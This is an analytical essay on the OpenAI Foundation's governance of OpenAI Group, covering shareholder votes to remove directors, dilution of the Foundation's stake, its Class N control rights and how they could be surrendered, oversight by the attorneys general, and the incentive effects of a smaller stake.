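The agreements with the attorneys general do not rule out this vote. The California Attorney General's memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole power" to appoint directors but only the "power" to remove them, and Delaware's terms make the same distinction (Delaware News, 2025). Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission* reported that the Foundation can replace directors at any time, which is correct but omits that shareholders can also remove them.

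The Foundation's ordinary shares appear to count in shareholder votes to remove directors. Not For Private Gain wrote that the 26% holding would make it harder for activist shareholders to remove a director the Foundation supported, which would be true only if those shares could vote.

Not For Private Gain says a dismissal takes "a two-thirds vote of the PBC's shareholders," which could mean two thirds of all outstanding shares or two thirds of the votes cast. The first reading is likelier, because Delaware's standard rule on removing directors counts every share entitled to vote, including those whose owners don't vote.

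### How many other shareholders must agree

If every share carries one vote, every holder votes and the Foundation opposes the dismissal, the proportion of other shareholders' votes needed is:

**(2/3) ÷ (1 − Foundation's stake)**

| Foundation's stake | Support needed among other shareholders | Votes the Foundation needs from allies to block, as a share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 90% | Just over 7% |
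| 22% | 85% | Just over 11% |
| 16% | 79% | Just over 17% |
| 10% | 74% | Just over 23% |
| 5% | 70% | Just over 28% |

Blocking a two-thirds vote takes more than a third of the votes, so the Foundation's 26% was never enough without allies, and dilution means it needs more of them. But even if the Foundation sold every ordinary share, its opponents would still have to win two thirds of the votes.

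The Foundation's share of the votes could be somewhat larger than its economic stake, because the 22% estimate includes shares that nobody can vote yet, such as those Amazon has not paid for. If preferred shares could not vote on dismissals, and they made up more than about a third of the company, the Foundation would have a veto with its present holding. But companies usually let preferred shareholders vote as if they had converted to common stock, so the table's figures are probably close.

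### Likely allies and opponents

A few large investors could decide the result. The estimates below include all the money promised in 2026 and assume that Microsoft bought few new shares.

| Holder | Estimated stake | Combined with the Foundation's 22% | Enough to block a dismissal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 23% | 45% | Yes |
| SoftBank | 13% | 35% | Yes, narrowly |
| Amazon | 6% | 28% | No |
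| Nvidia | At least 3% | 25% | No |
| Staff and all other investors | About 33% | 55% | Yes, if about a third of them agree |

Opponents of a director therefore need the support of both Microsoft and SoftBank. That would be hard to get in an ordinary business dispute, because the big shareholders have conflicting interests. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, each want to sell OpenAI more cloud computing. The big shareholders would be more likely to agree if the directors held back a profitable product, since that would hurt every investor.

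Staff might well side with the investors. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, as Stokel-Walker recounts, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Staff and investors prevailed even though neither group had a vote on the directors at the time. But this dispute was about one popular executive, and staff might be more divided over whether a model was safe to release.

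Dilution will also shrink the stakes of the Foundation's potential allies. Suppose Microsoft and SoftBank neither buy nor sell for ten years. In the slow decline described earlier, the Foundation would have 16.2% and Microsoft about 18.6%, which together would still be just enough to block a director's dismissal. With heavy fundraising and larger grants, the Foundation would have 8.3%, Microsoft about 14.4% and SoftBank about 8.0%. Together, the three would hold less than 31% and would need other shareholders' votes to block a dismissal.

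### Low turnout

Shareholders who do not vote help the Foundation, and they help it most if the two-thirds requirement applies to all outstanding shares, because not voting then has the same effect as voting against the dismissal. The table shows how much support the dismissal needs among the other shareholders who vote, assuming the Foundation votes all its shares against it.

| Turnout among other shareholders | 22% stake, all shares counted | 22% stake, votes cast counted | 10% stake, all shares counted | 10% stake, votes cast counted |
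|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | 85% | 74% | 74% |
| 90% | 95% | 88% | 82% | 75% |
| 80% | Impossible | 90% | 93% | 76% |
| 60% | Impossible | 98% | Impossible | 79% |

If only votes cast are counted, the Foundation's 22% stake gives it a veto when turnout among other shareholders falls below about 56%. With a 10% stake, it would have a veto only if their turnout fell below 22%.

A few companies hold large stakes in OpenAI today and can easily take part in a vote. They may not need a meeting, because Delaware law lets shareholders act by signing a written consent unless the company's certificate of incorporation forbids it. A written consent needs as many votes as a meeting where every share is present, so the 100% row applies under either rule.

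A stock market listing would probably make dismissals harder. Individual investors in listed companies often do not vote, and many companies end shareholders' right to act by written consent when they go public. That could partly offset the effect of a smaller Foundation stake.

### A dispute over two years

Suppose the company's nine directors vote 5–4 to delay a model for safety reasons. Angry investors then win the two-thirds vote needed to remove directors, and they dismiss three of the five who supported the delay.

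| Time | Event | Company directors for and against the delay |
|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | The board votes for the delay | 5–4 |
| February, year 1 | Shareholders dismiss three supporters | 2–4 |
| Days later | The Foundation appoints three new supporters | 5–4 |
| February, year 2 | The yearly limit resets, and shareholders dismiss three more | 2–4 |
| Days later | The Foundation appoints three more supporters | 5–4 |
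| December, year 2 | Shareholders must wait until February to act again | 5–4 |

The shareholders have now dismissed six directors without appointing any. The Foundation could also have ended the dispute at any time by replacing the four directors who opposed the delay.

This depends on who controls the Foundation's board, where other shareholders have no vote. A director dismissed from the company's board keeps any seat on the Foundation's board. If the Foundation's two independent members, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, agreed with the five original supporters, seven of that board's eleven members would support the delay, enough to appoint the replacements. Neither the California memorandum nor Not For Private Gain's account of the certificate mentions a ban on reappointing directors whom shareholders dismissed.

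Shareholders could still gain a temporary advantage by dismissing directors. Until the Foundation appoints replacements, the remaining directors could vote 4–2 to reverse the delay. The Safety and Security Committee could still halt the release, but it could not halt a commercial decision. The Foundation would be wise to have replacements ready before a dismissal vote.

A short vacancy could also protect the chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (Drecksler, 2026) cites David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, as saying that two thirds of the directors who are not employees must agree to dismiss the chief executive. Altman is the only employee among the nine directors, so dismissing him would take six of the other eight. If shareholders first removed three of six directors who were ready to dismiss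 him, only three of the remaining five (60%) would support it, which is too few until the Foundation fills the seats.

The more lasting effect would be on whom the Foundation chooses. Good candidates may refuse a job they expect to lose within a year, and the Foundation may prefer people whom investors will accept. Not For Private Gain rightly argued that any power of this kind weakens the Foundation's control. But the threat of removal is weak while it requires 85% of the other votes, and becomes more credible as the Foundation's stake shrinks.

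Investors may also have little reason to use the removal vote. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors, all of whom also sat on the company's board, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Shareholders are more likely to need the vote if the Foundation appoints directors who are more independent of the business.

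### Mergers and changes to the certificate

Holders of ordinary shares may also get to vote when the company merges, sells substantially all its assets or amends its certificate of incorporation. Under Delaware's usual rule, the directors must first approve the action, and then holders of a majority of all outstanding voting shares must agree. A company's certificate can require a larger majority or give some shares no vote.

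Unlike Anthropic's founders, the Foundation has no known majority in these votes, so it depends on its consent rights to stop a merger or a change to the mission. Its ordinary shares matter more when it wants shareholders to approve something, because consent rights don't give it any additional votes.

| Foundation's stake | Support needed among other shareholders if the Foundation votes against | Support needed among other shareholders if the Foundation votes in favor |
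|---|---|---|
| 26% | Just under 68% | Just over 32% |
| 22% | Just over 64% | Just under 36% |
| 10% | Just under 56% | Just over 44% |
| 5% | Just under 53% | Just over 47% |

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the principles by which it pursues its mission, contains a possible example. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it, though Not For Private Gain notes that this commitment is not part of the certificate and so does not legally bind the company. The directors could offer staff or computing power without a shareholder vote, but they would probably need one to merge with the other project. With 22% of the votes, the Foundation would have to persuade a little over a third of the other shareholders to accept a deal that might cost them money. With 5%, it would have to persuade almost half, so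 dilution does reduce what the Foundation can accomplish in this respect.

Shareholders can vote on some measures that allow further dilution. The certificate limits how many shares OpenAI can issue, and the directors need shareholders' approval to raise the limit. While OpenAI is private, approval usually takes a majority of all voting shares. Once it lists, Delaware generally requires only more votes for the increase than against it. Stock exchanges also require a shareholder vote before a listed company privately sells new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing stock at a discount. With 22% of the votes, the Foundation could not block either measure if the other shareholders turned out and all voted in favor, but the directors it appoints could decline to propose them.

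Until 2020, Delaware required two thirds of a company's outstanding shares to approve ending its status as a public benefit corporation. It now requires only a majority. The Foundation and Microsoft, with 45% between them, could have blocked the change under the old rule but would now need the support of other shareholders. However, ending OpenAI's status would almost certainly involve amending Article III, which states the public benefit, so the Foundation could veto it even with no ordinary shares.

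### Suing over the public benefit

Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law sets the 2% ownership minimum for suing directors over the public benefit. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

Dilution is very unlikely to take the Foundation below the 2% minimum. At the rates in the fast decline, 3% dilution and 5% sales every year, its stake would take about 29 years to fall from 21.9% to 2%. To reach 2% by sales alone, the Foundation would have to sell more than 90% of its current shares. Once OpenAI lists, the minimum will drop to $2 million of stock. At the November valuation, that is less than 0.0002% of the company, while a 2% stake is worth $25 billion.

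The Foundation has little need for this right while it can replace the directors. The right would become useful if the Foundation gave up its Class N stock but kept some ordinary shares.

A listing would matter more to other shareholders. Microsoft or SoftBank could already sue alone, but most investors would have to join with others to reach the 2% needed to sue. After the listing, anyone with at least $2 million of shares could sue. That could include a former employee or a fund that thought the directors were neglecting the mission or profit, respectively. Aguilar and Bracy expect the tension between returns and charitable duties to end in "a legal reckoning" at ordinary investors' expense.

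Such a suit would be hard to win. Delaware law protects directors' balancing decisions if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the outcome and did not make a decision that no person of sound judgment would approve. On safety and security, the certificate also forbids the directors to consider shareholders' financial interests, so an investor could not easily complain that the directors had ignored those interests. The directors' commercial ties could give plaintiffs a better argument, because courts give less protection to directors with a personal interest in the decision.

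## How the special rights could be amended or given up

As far as the public documents show, neither OpenAI Group nor its investors can take the Class N stock away from the Foundation. But the Foundation's board can give it up, and nine of its eleven members also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware would probably get 21 days' notice. They have no veto, but they could sue to stop the change.

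The California Attorney General's memorandum leaves the decision "whether to relinquish the Class N Common Stock, if ever," to the Foundation's board. OpenAI had sounded firmer in May 2025, when it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business and that this "will not change." The memorandum, which a court can enforce, contains no such promise. The Foundation's consent rights protect it from the company and its investors, but they do not prevent its own board from giving up the stock.

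### Four routes

The table assumes that Delaware's usual rules on shareholder votes apply.

| Route | Who must approve | 21 days' notice to the attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation surrenders its Class N stock | The Foundation's board | Probably, though the memorandum does not list surrender |
| The company amends its certificate to weaken the stock | The company's board, its shareholders and the Foundation | Yes |
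| The company merges with another or sells itself | The company's board, its shareholders and the Foundation | Yes, if control of the company changes |
| The company adopts a new share structure for a listing | The company's board and its shareholders, plus the Foundation if the change harms the Class N stock | Only if the change materially reduces the Class N rights |

The simplest way for the Foundation to give up its special rights would be to hand the stock that carries them back to the company, perhaps in return for cash or ordinary shares. Other shareholders would not normally vote on this. The Foundation would lose its power to appoint directors and all six consent rights at once.

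Under the notice rule, the Foundation must notify the attorney general before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, an amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The rule does not list surrender of the Class N stock, but surrender would almost certainly amount to a change of control, since the Foundation's control rests on that stock. Not For Private Gain read the rule as covering any transaction that narrows the Foundation's rights over the company. However, a lawyer could argue that the Foundation "consents" only to what others propose, not to its own decisions.

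Surrendering the Class N stock could also weaken the notice rule. The duty to give notice arises when the Foundation is about to consent. If the Foundation no longer held the stock, the company could change the mission without its consent, so on a literal reading the attorneys general would lose their warning of that change too.

An amendment to the certificate is harder to pass. Delaware law gives a class of stock a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special powers. The Foundation is the only Class N holder, so it could block such an amendment even without its consent rights.

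That separate vote does not automatically apply to mergers, and companies have used mergers to remove special rights when they could not do so by amendment. But OpenAI's certificate extends the Foundation's consent right to harmful changes made "by way of merger or otherwise." In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Delaware's Supreme Court let preferred shareholders vote on a merger because their certificate used similar words. So if a merger turned the Class N stock into ordinary shares, the company would need the Foundation's approval even if OpenAI's existing shareholders kept most of the votes. A merger in which OpenAI only issues ordinary shares to buy a smaller company would not change the Class N stock.

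The special rights are most likely to change if OpenAI goes public, because companies usually adopt a new certificate of incorporation when they list. US stock exchanges would not force OpenAI to drop the Class N stock, since they accept companies with unequal voting rights. Anthropic registered for a listing in November 2026 with its Class T share in place. Any pressure to weaken the Foundation's rights would therefore come from investors or the directors.

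They might prefer a change that looks modest to a full surrender of the rights. For example, the new certificate could end the Class N rights if the Foundation's economic stake fell below 10%. The Foundation would keep full control on the day of the listing, but in the fast decline described earlier, its stake would fall to 9.7% after ten years, and it could then lose that control. The Foundation would have to approve such a clause and notify the attorneys general first.

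### What the attorneys general can do in 21 days

A notice that omits any material fact does not count as filed, so the 21 days do not begin. If the Foundation sent notice of a merger on 1 March 2027 but did not supply the merger agreement until 12 March, the earliest date it could consent would move from 22 March to 2 April. In the meantime, the attorney general could demand more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

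After that the Foundation may go ahead. The memorandum gives the attorney general no right to approve or refuse the change, although its reference to the cost of "making the determination" might suggest a power to decide. To prevent the change, the attorney general would have to persuade the Foundation to drop the plan or ask a court to block it.

Three weeks is little time to prepare such a case. The Delaware Department of Justice's review of OpenAI's original plan took about 18 times as long, from 9 October 2024 to 28 October 2025. California's investigation took a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). But both offices now know OpenAI much better. Under the memorandum, senior company staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of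 a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year.

The attorneys general have already shown that they can change OpenAI's plans without a veto or a lawsuit. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) acknowledges that its board decided in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control after talks with both offices. Delaware's office credits its own "engagement and prompting" for the decision. OpenAI was in a hurry to finish the restructuring and could not easily do so while two states threatened to sue. It would be in a similar position before a stock market listing, because few investors want to buy shares in a company when control of it is about to be disputed in court. The attorneys general would have less leverage if the Foundation gave up its special rights at a time when OpenAI faced no deadline.

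Their protection is also not permanent. The Foundation and California's attorney general can end the memorandum by written agreement. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor might be more willing to let the Foundation give up control.

### Whether the charity could lawfully give up control

The Foundation's directors owe legal duties to the charity, its mission and the public. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity." If the directors gave up control in breach of their duties, the attorney general of Delaware or California could ask a court to stop or reverse the decision. Members of the public generally cannot bring such a case, so enforcement depends largely on whether the attorneys general choose to act.

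The Foundation would find it very hard to defend giving up its control for nothing. Suppose that doing so raised the price of every ordinary share by 2%, an invented figure. At the November valuation of $1.25 trillion, shareholders would gain $25 billion in total. The Foundation's estimated 21.9% stake would gain about $5.5 billion, and the other $19.5 billion would be a gift from the charity to private investors. Federal tax law and charity law both restrict such gifts. The gift would be larger if the Foundation's stake were smaller. At 8.3%, the lowest of the ten-year estimates, it would be $22.9 billion.

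It is less clear whether a fair price would make the surrender lawful. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued in April 2025 that removing nonprofit control would violate the special duty owed to the charity's beneficiaries, because control over how OpenAI develops AGI is so important to the charity's purpose. On this view, no payment would be enough, since money for grants cannot replace the power to stop a dangerous project.

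OpenAI's board evidently took a different view in December 2024, when it proposed to exchange control for shares at a price set with independent advisers. No court ruled on that plan because OpenAI withdrew it. California's attorney general later relied on the recapitalization being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, which shows that he considered a fair price necessary. Because the nonprofit kept control in that deal, it is unclear whether he would have considered a fair price sufficient for giving control up.

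The open letter's argument seems right in most cases, though probably not all. If OpenAI were close to bankruptcy and its only rescuer insisted on appointing the directors, the Foundation might do more for its mission by giving up control for a good price than by keeping control of a company about to close. Giving up control to raise the share price before a listing would be much harder to justify.

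The overlap between the boards would make any surrender easier to challenge. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors who sit on both sides of a deal owe full loyalty to each company and must show that the deal is entirely fair. That case involved two businesses, but if a court applied the same test to the Foundation, its directors would have to prove that both the price and the way they reached it were fair.

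In November 2026, California sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, so the suit will probably not settle what charity law requires of the Foundation's directors. But it makes the threat of legal action by the state more believable.

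### Who would decide

The nine shared directors could approve a surrender of the special rights over the objections of both Foundation-only directors. The memorandum does not reserve the decision for those two. Under Delaware's usual rules, six directors are enough for a meeting and a majority of those present can decide, so four votes could be enough unless the Foundation's bylaws require more.

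The memorandum required a second Foundation-only director, alongside Zico Kolter, within a year of the recapitalization. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. California required "at least one current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which might have meant that someone already on that board in 2025 should leave the company's board. Delaware simply required two directors who do not serve on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which is otherwise very critical of OpenAI, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

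The appointment reduced the overlap only slightly, because the Foundation had added two directors to both boards in July.

| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2026 | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Late July 2026 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Since 9 September 2026 | 11 | 9 (82%) |

The July appointees were David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected their arrival with the planned listing. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low, and that he was joining to support safety oversight. He seems unlikely to support giving up the special rights, but he has only one vote.

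Some directors also have money at stake in OpenAI's business decisions. The *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo, who sit on both boards, own shares in Cerebras. Such ties give directors reasons to want OpenAI to keep growing, and giving up control might look attractive if investors offered more money in return, though the ties do not show that a director would vote to do so.

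The Foundation also has few independent advisers to warn its directors. A lawyer employed by the for-profit signed the California memorandum on the Foundation's behalf. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers train the shared directors on their duties to each organization. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. If the board considers giving up its special rights, it should hire its own lawyers and require the agreement of both Foundation-only directors.

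The shared directors have a self-interested reason to keep the Class N stock. If they gave it up, investors would presumably elect the company's directors and could replace them. For the same reason, founders rarely give up special voting shares. The greater danger is therefore that the directors will keep control but not use it, rather than give it up casually. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he had seen no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later testified that his committee had formally requested two delays, which is some evidence against Weissman's view, at least on safety.

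Control could also shift without any change to the stock. The Foundation's directors appear to choose their own successors, so replacing a few retiring directors could matter as much as amending the certificate. The attorneys general would have no right to review these appointments in advance because the notice rule does not cover them.

### Unanswered questions about a listing

Not For Private Gain made three requests about the planned listing in September 2026. It wanted OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation would keep its Class N powers under the new share structure and that the Safety and Security Committee would keep its contractual rights. It also wanted the Foundation to publish its approval if the listing involved any of the six actions that need that approval.

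The last request would be the most useful in practice. The attorneys general would learn about a serious weakening of the Class N stock through the notice rule, but the Foundation does not have to tell the public. It also does not have to notify anyone before approving some smaller changes, such as new Corporate Governance Guidelines. Investors would see the new certificate in OpenAI's registration document, but without the written approval they would not know what the Foundation had agreed to or why.

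OpenAI's first annual report on progress toward its mission was the natural place to explain what will happen to the Foundation's control after a listing. The memorandum requires the company to publish a report at least once a year, which suggests a deadline of late October 2026. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had published no report by September, and none appears to have become public by early December.

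If OpenAI plans to leave the Class N stock alone, it would lose little by saying so. Companies often say little while regulators review a registration document, so its silence does not prove that it has another plan. But OpenAI should answer the question publicly before it sells shares, because investors who buy expecting the Foundation's control to end could later press for that.

### Whether investors' money threatens control

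Lévesque (2026) argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies, despite their different legal structures, all "ultimately move to the beat of the market" because they need so much capital. If so, the Foundation might give up its special rights if an investor with enough money asked for them.

The events of 2024 and 2025 support this argument. The board said its December 2024 plan to end nonprofit control would help OpenAI raise money, and according to OpenAI, investors had made their funding conditional on a new structure. SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

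OpenAI then restructured without ending nonprofit control. SoftBank still completed its investment, by then worth $41 billion, two months later, according to Bizz Buzz. Investors committed another $122 billion in the first months of 2026. They seem to have cared more about getting ordinary equity without profit caps than about who appointed the directors.

The nonprofit still gave up its claim to profits above the caps and its direct management of the business. Not For Private Gain called the new powers a "significant downgrade" from the old ones. The need for capital therefore weakened the nonprofit's control but did not remove its right to appoint directors.

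That right survived largely because two attorneys general insisted on it, in negotiations that took 18 months, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. OpenAI's board had been willing to give it up. At least seven of the Foundation's eleven current directors, including Taylor and Altman, were on that board in December 2024. *Not For Private Gain* (2025) took the board's reversal as a sign that it was open-minded and responsive to outside concerns. That may be true, but the same people could later be persuaded to give the right up after all. The attorneys general look like a stronger safeguard than the board's commitment to keeping control.

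No public evidence shows that the 2026 investors obtained any term affecting the Class N stock. The company did not amend its certificate between the recapitalization and September, so the March round did not change the stock's written rights. The investors may have private contracts, one of which could oblige the company to propose a new share structure when it lists. Such a promise would not bind the Foundation unless the Foundation had also agreed to it. Not For Private Gain knew of no event by September that would have required notice to the attorneys general.

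Less is known about the November round, which came after that review. US rules generally require a company to file its certificate and important contracts with its registration document, so any promise investors have obtained about the Class N stock should become public before OpenAI lists.

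## How a smaller stake changes the Foundation's incentives

With a smaller stake, the Foundation would lose less money by delaying an OpenAI product for safety reasons, because other shareholders would bear more of the cost. It would also lose less by tolerating bad management. Neither effect is likely to be large yet, because the Foundation's shares are worth about twice as much as in October 2025, even though its percentage has fallen, and most of its directors also serve the company.

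### The standard argument against controllers with small stakes

*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) argues that when a controller owns little of a company, the other shareholders lose the protections they usually have against bad decisions. If nobody controls a company, shareholders can replace managers who perform badly. If one shareholder owns most of it, the others can't replace that person, but the majority owner bears most of the financial loss from any mistake. Shareholders can't replace a controller with a small stake either, and that controller bears little of the loss.

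Suppose a controller owns a fraction *a* of a company. An action would lower the company's value by L but give the controller a private benefit of B, which other shareholders do not receive. The controller bears only *a* × L of the loss, and so gains from the action if:

**B > a × L**, which is the same as **L < B ÷ a**

| Controller's stake | Loss to the company below which a $1 billion private benefit makes the action worthwhile for the controller |
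|---|---|
| 30% | $3.3 billion |
| 26% | $3.8 billion |
| 22% | $4.5 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion |
| 5% | $20 billion |

The limit rises faster as the stake gets smaller. A drop from 30% to 26% raises it by about $0.5 billion, while a drop from 10% to 5% raises it by $10 billion. Bebchuk and Kastiel are most concerned about controllers who own less than 15% of a company. The Foundation's stake would fall below 15% in five of the six earlier ten-year illustrations.

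*Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) applies the same reasoning to a choice between two projects, counting the controller's private benefit as part of each project's total value. A controller who owns a fraction *a* of the shares prefers the worse project if the difference in value is less than (1 − *a*) ÷ *a* times the extra private benefit it provides. If that extra benefit equals 3% of the worse project's value, a controller with half the shares prefers the worse project unless the better one is worth at least 3% more. The threshold rises to 8.5% with a 26% stake and to 57% with a 5% stake.

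Private benefits can be nonfinancial. Bebchuk and Kastiel's examples include staying on as chief executive for too long, expanding the company for prestige, and choosing a strategy that would "move the world in a direction that the controller favors." A charity that controls a company to pursue a mission fits the last description well.

### Applying the argument to a charity

Suppose delaying a finished model for more safety work would reduce OpenAI's value by $100 billion. The delay would cost the Foundation $26 billion if it owned 26% of the company, and $5 billion if it owned 5%. The larger sum is more than the Foundation's entire $25 billion grant commitment. If the directors thought the delay would do as much good as $15 billion of grants, they would have a reason to order it with a 5% stake but not with a 26% stake.

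In the standard theory, a controller with a 5% stake who ordered the delay would be abusing its power, because other shareholders would lose $95 billion for the controller's benefit. But here the delay benefits the public, and the share price only partly reflects public safety. A sole owner who cared only about money would release the model unless an accident threatened the company itself. A small stake could therefore reduce a bias toward releasing models too early.

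A smaller stake could also make the Foundation too cautious. If the delay prevented $15 billion of harm but deprived people of $100 billion of useful services, the public would be worse off. The Foundation's mission covers those lost services too, so its directors should count them regardless of the size of its stake, but a 5% stake would give them less financial reason to do so than a larger one.

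The mission-only rule should keep this calculation out of safety decisions. As worded in the California Attorney General's memorandum, the rule most naturally means that directors must also ignore the value of the Foundation's shares, because the Foundation is itself a stockholder. A director could argue that the shares pay for grants, which serve the mission. But accepting that argument would make the rule almost meaningless, since any profit could pay for grants.

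The size of the stake can have more influence on decisions the rule doesn't cover, such as lobbying. It also affects how much the Foundation loses from self-dealing. If the company overpaid a director's business by $1 billion, the Foundation would lose $260 million with a 26% stake but only $50 million with a 5% stake. Dilution would therefore make it easier for careless directors to ignore such a deal, as well as for conscientious ones to order a delay.

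### Percentages and dollars

Bebchuk and Kastiel acknowledge that growth in a company's value can partly offset the effect of a smaller percentage stake. In the Foundation's case, growth may have more than offset it.

| Date | Foundation's stake | Its loss if the company loses $100 billion | Its loss if the share price falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 26% | $26 billion | $13 billion |
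| November 2026 | 21.9% (estimate) | $22 billion | $27 billion |
| End of 2036, fast decline, share price doubled | 9.7% (illustration) | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Losing one large contract would cost the company a fixed sum, so the third column applies. A delay that let a competitor take the lead would probably cost a proportion of the company's value. In that case the fourth column applies, and the Foundation has twice as much to lose as in October 2025.

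The effect also depends on why the percentage falls. When the company sells new shares at a fair price, the Foundation's holding keeps its value, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost the Foundation as much as before. When the Foundation sells its own shares, it has less exposure to such a fall. Selling $25 billion of shares at the November price would reduce its loss from a 10% fall by $2.5 billion. If the Foundation wants more financial freedom to delay products, it should diversify rather than wait for dilution.

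### Grants and the directors' own interests

The Foundation's dependence on OpenAI stock gives its directors a respectable reason to put growth first, because a higher share price can pay for more medical research. That reason is weak at the present pace of giving, since the Foundation's holding would still cover the $25 billion commitment if the share price fell by 90% from its November level. The reason would be stronger if the Foundation gave away 5% of its holding each year. A 10% fall in the share price would then cut annual grants by about $1.4 billion, more than the $1 billion minimum the Foundation set for its first year of large grants.

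The directors' view of the Foundation's job may matter more than this arithmetic. According to Not For Private Gain, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." Directors who share that view would worry more about the value of the shares than about whether to delay a model.

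The standard theory also assumes that the controller personally receives both the private benefit and a share of the loss. The Foundation's directors do not own its shares, and diluting its stake does not reduce their personal interests in their reputations and business ties. The *OpenAI Report Card* objects that the shared directors must protect the mission "even as they seek higher valuations" for the company. 80,000 Hours, summarizing its interview with Tyler Whitmer, concluded that the Safety and Security Committee has real power but may lack the will to use it.

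OpenAI defends the shared board as a way "to avoid fragmented governance." That aim is reasonable, since two boards that often disagreed could leave the company unable to act. But if the shared directors favor the company, they will probably do so whether the Foundation owns 22% or 5%.

### Whether the warrant rewards speed

Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that the warrant's tenfold condition encourages the Foundation to favor speed when caution might serve the public better. It said this incentive could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models.

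The objection would be strongest if an early peak in the share price counted. OpenAI's wording suggests that only the price in October 2040 counts. In that case, a six-month delay in 2027 would not reduce the warrant's value as long as the share price recovered over the following 13 years. A delay shortly before expiration could substantially reduce its value, as could an earlier delay that let a competitor permanently overtake OpenAI.

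The earlier illustration for 2040 shows how expensive a delay could be. For every 100 shares that existed in October 2025, the warrant covers 10, and the Foundation still owns 22.6 of its original 26. Suppose a delay would reduce the share price from 12.5 times its October 2025 level to 11 times.

| Holding | Value without the delay | Value with the delay | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | $1,413 billion | $1,243 billion | 12% |
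| Warrant | $125 billion | $50 billion | 60% |

Above the tenfold mark, the warrant would make the Foundation lose as much from each fall in the share price as if it owned about 21% of the company instead of 14%. This could cancel much of the effect of dilution on the Foundation's incentives, but only if OpenAI had become extraordinarily valuable, which is probably when its safety decisions would matter most.

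The warrant also rewards risk-taking. Suppose a cautious strategy would bring the share price to ten times its October 2025 level, while a risky one would have an equal chance of bringing it to 6 or 14 times that level. The ordinary shares would have the same expected value under either strategy. But the warrant would pay nothing under the cautious strategy, and would have a 50% chance of paying $200 billion under the risky one. This seems a more serious problem than the reward for speed, because it exists even if only the final price counts.

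### How investors and courts might respond

When a shareholder with a 26% stake orders an expensive delay, other investors can see that it shares the loss. If it owned only 5%, they might suspect it of being too willing to spend their money. Investors who expected frequent delays would also pay less for new shares, so the Foundation would lose money by losing their trust, even if its percentage were small. If OpenAI raised $60 billion in a listing at a share price 10% below November's, the Foundation's stake would barely change, at 20.8% instead of 20.9%, but it would be worth about $27 billion less.

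In 2025, Delaware changed its definition of a controlling shareholder to cover anyone who holds at least a third of the votes or has a contractual right to appoint most of the board, according to *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School, 2025). The Foundation appoints the whole board, so it would probably count as a controller however few ordinary shares it owned. Delaware courts look closely at deals in which a controller benefits at other shareholders' expense. A large cash gift from OpenAI to the Foundation could be such a deal, but a delay for safety reasons is less likely to count because it brings the Foundation no money.

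CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware's Dual Class Dilemma* argues that courts should go further and, when a controller with a small stake can remove directors, review even decisions with no obvious conflict of interest more closely. If they did, a smaller stake could expose more of the board's decisions to challenge, although the mission-only rule would still give the directors a good defense of a genuine safety delay.

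Better disclosure would help investors judge this risk before they buy. Bebchuk and Kastiel recommend that companies disclose how far a controller can reduce its stake without losing control. The Foundation appears able to reduce its stake to zero and still keep control. Aguilar and Bracy have called on the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to get involved.

### Whether ownership aligns or corrupts

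OpenAI presents the Foundation's ordinary shares as a way of "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth." Taylor relies on the same idea when he argues that the company's success leaves more for charity.

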